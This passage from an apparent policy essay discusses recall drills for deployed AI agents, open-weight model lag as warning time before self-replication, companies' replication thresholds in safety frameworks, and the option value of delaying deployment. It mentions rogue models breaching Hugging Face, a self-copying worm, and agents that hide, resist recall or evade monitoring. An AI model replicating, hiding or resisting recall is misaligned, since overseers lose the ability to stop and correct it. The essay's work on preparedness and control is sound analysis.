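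That is very fast, but it covers only the last step of a recall. People first have to notice the problem, decide to act and find every copy. In July, OpenAI spent nine days searching for the last version of its research model, and a faster off-switch wouldn't have shortened that search.

In a more demanding drill, an auditor could place 200 harmless copies of an agent with 20 hosting companies in eight countries. A few senior people at each company would agree to this, but the staff who handle complaints wouldn't know about it. The auditor would report a single copy late on a Sunday and record how long it takes to stop half the copies, 95% of them, and all of them.

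Copies in a drill wouldn't resist, so a real recall would probably take longer. A failed drill is therefore stronger evidence that deployment can't be reversed than a successful drill is that it can. Companies that prepared well and still couldn't find 200 obedient copies in a month would be unlikely to find 200 that were hiding.

A simpler test would be a drill in which people do the agents' work. A hospital could switch off its pharmacy agents for one weekend each year and record how long staff took to get back to filling the usual number of orders without making more mistakes. If that time rose from four hours to two days, and the next year nobody could do the work at all, the hospital would learn before any emergency that it could no longer reverse the deployment in practice.

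Some organisations have unexpectedly had to work without the systems they relied on. In May 2021, criminals locked the computers of Ireland's public health service, and staff went back to pen and paper while technicians spent about four months restoring them. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but stayed open. Although they had lost the use of their records and equipment, they still had the people who knew how to do the work.

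### How much warning the open-weight lag gives

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough measure of how long defenders have before a dangerous ability appears in models that nobody can withdraw. If a closed model becomes able to replicate in the wild, and open models are five months behind, defenders have about five months to prepare.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at 93 days on December 3. He took the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a general index of ability and looked for the first publicly available closed model to score as high, which was Claude Fable 5.1. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177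 days behind.

For cybersecurity, Lee and Barry estimated a lag about twice as long in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Their October estimate for Epoch AI is based on GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on a cybersecurity index. That score falls between those Epoch AI gives for GPT-5.4, from March (157), and GPT-5.5, from April (162).

The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. Closed models improved unusually quickly at hacking in the spring. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, which left open models further behind. The estimates also compare different open models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out almost three weeks after Epoch AI published its figure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports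 that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in tests on three simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June, five months before Kimi's weights.

Open models can be closer to closed ones in hacking than in other skills. In July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that this open model's overall ability was similar to that of a closed model released six months earlier, while its hacking ability matched that of one released four months earlier. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

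The warning time for replication is therefore probably between three and ten months. The hacking figures seem the better guide, because a worm has to break into machines and carry out long tasks without help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier in hacking by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

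Defenders can do useful work in a few months. Those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the five months or so before Fasano and colleagues described GLM-5.3 as a comparable open model. But fixing machines takes longer than finding flaws, and many owners are slow to install fixes, as they were with Conficker. Attackers can also learn from the fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

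There may also be no warning. If somebody steals a closed model's weights, the lag for that model is zero. An open model may also have an ability that nobody has discovered. The Toronto worm's model had been out for months before anyone showed what it could do with the right scaffolding. Raschka's estimate of the lag could also be too short, because he points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would give the companies more warning, but everyone else would benefit only if the companies told them.

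### Replication as a warning threshold in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. Between October 2024 and April 2025, three leading companies downgraded or dropped the warning threshold for models that can replicate without help, although it would seem an obvious one to have.

Anthropic changed its policy first, replacing its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities in general. Reaching it leads to more testing and preparation but doesn't automatically require stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a warning level for models that could rent hardware and keep additional copies of themselves running on it. The February 2025 version dropped this level and added levels for a model's ability to undermine human control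 by deception.

OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy", partly because a model would need autonomy to copy itself out of the company's control. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which cover abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability meets those criteria only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

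Few risks meet the last of these criteria as well as replication does. The Decoder describes the research categories as areas that people don't understand well or can't yet test properly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company can't defend itself by preparing only for dangers it can describe in detail, least of all against autonomous replication. OpenAI's reasoning was defensible in early 2025, when most tests covered only separate skills or copying that didn't require a break-in. It is much weaker now that Palisade and the Toronto team have measured how often agents complete the whole process of breaking in and copying themselves, though only against easy targets.

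Replication has since reappeared, in a different form, in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory and expects that they may change substantially. One example of the top tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand "against active countermeasures". But that tier also describes a model so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect whether it is evading control, so a company might be unable to tell that its model had reached the tier. A lower threshold, such as replicating on a poorly defended test network, would give a clearer and earlier warning.

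In the same document, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. This is a sensible rule for uncertain cases, and applying it to replication would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to deploy.

A threshold also has to change what a company does. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes experts who thought, after the attack on Hugging Face, that the models might already have reached a category in which OpenAI's rules required it to act. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework by August. A new model, Astra, had come close to the critical threshold for hacking. Revising the rules after such an attack is reasonable, but a threshold is a weak safeguard if a company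 can move it as its models approach it.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments and companies will have to decide about deployment before they have most of these measurements. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where someone must decide whether to develop wild land that later evidence may show was worth more undeveloped. They showed that irreversibility should make this person more reluctant to develop the land, even if they don't mind taking risks. Waiting lets them use what they learn, and economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open option value.

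Suppose deploying an agent now brings a benefit of 10, in any unit, and has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm per period until people complete a recall. If recall takes one period, the expected harm is 5% of 100, or 5, and deployment has a net value of 5. If recall takes 20 periods, the expected harm is 100 and the net value is minus 90, even though the agent is just as useful and no more likely to cause harm. Deployment breaks even when recall takes two periods.

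Suppose nobody knows whether recall would be quick or slow. If the chance of a slow recall is p, deploying now is worth 5 − 95p on average, which is positive only if p is below about 5.3%. The company could instead run a drill first and deploy only if recall is quick. If the drill is reliable and the delay lowers the value of deploying by 1, this plan is worth 4 × (1 − p) on average.

| Chance that recall is slow | Deploy now | Run a drill first |
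|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 1% | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| 3% | 2.15 | 3.88 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.80 |
| 20% | −14.00 | 3.20 |

At a 3% chance of a slow recall, deploying now looks worthwhile compared with never deploying, but running the drill first is worth almost twice as much. The drill is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 1.1%, and few people could honestly claim to be sure it is lower while most of the measurements are still unknown.

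The example holds only if the drill shows how a real recall would go. If the harm comes from agents that hide or resist, recalling them could be slow even if obedient copies stopped within a day during the drill. If people learn nothing by waiting, waiting has no option value and only causes delay.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that delay can also cause irreversible harm. If agents could bring a new drug to patients six months sooner, some patients would die waiting if the agents were delayed. A company that waits might also lose its market to a less careful rival, or leave defenders without agents they need.

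In the example, waiting is less attractive when delay causes a larger loss. If the loss is 4 instead of 1, running the drill first is better only when the chance of a slow recall is above about 4.3%. If the loss is more than 5, the drill is never worth waiting for, and the company should either deploy at once or not at all. Sunstein is right that irreversibility can't settle the decision by itself, because there may be irreversible losses on both sides.

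A government that has delayed deployment too long can usually still approve it, and the losses from waiting then stop growing. If it has deployed agents it can't recall, the losses continue whatever it decides. This difference disappears if waiting also takes away the government's choice, for example because a rival releases similar agents in the meantime.

Companies can often release a closed model in stages, which isn't possible with an open-weight model. A developer could offer the model to 1% of its customers, ask them to keep enough trained staff to manage without it, and expand access only as recall drills succeed. Those customers would get the benefits early, and the developer would learn things that might not show up in laboratory tests.
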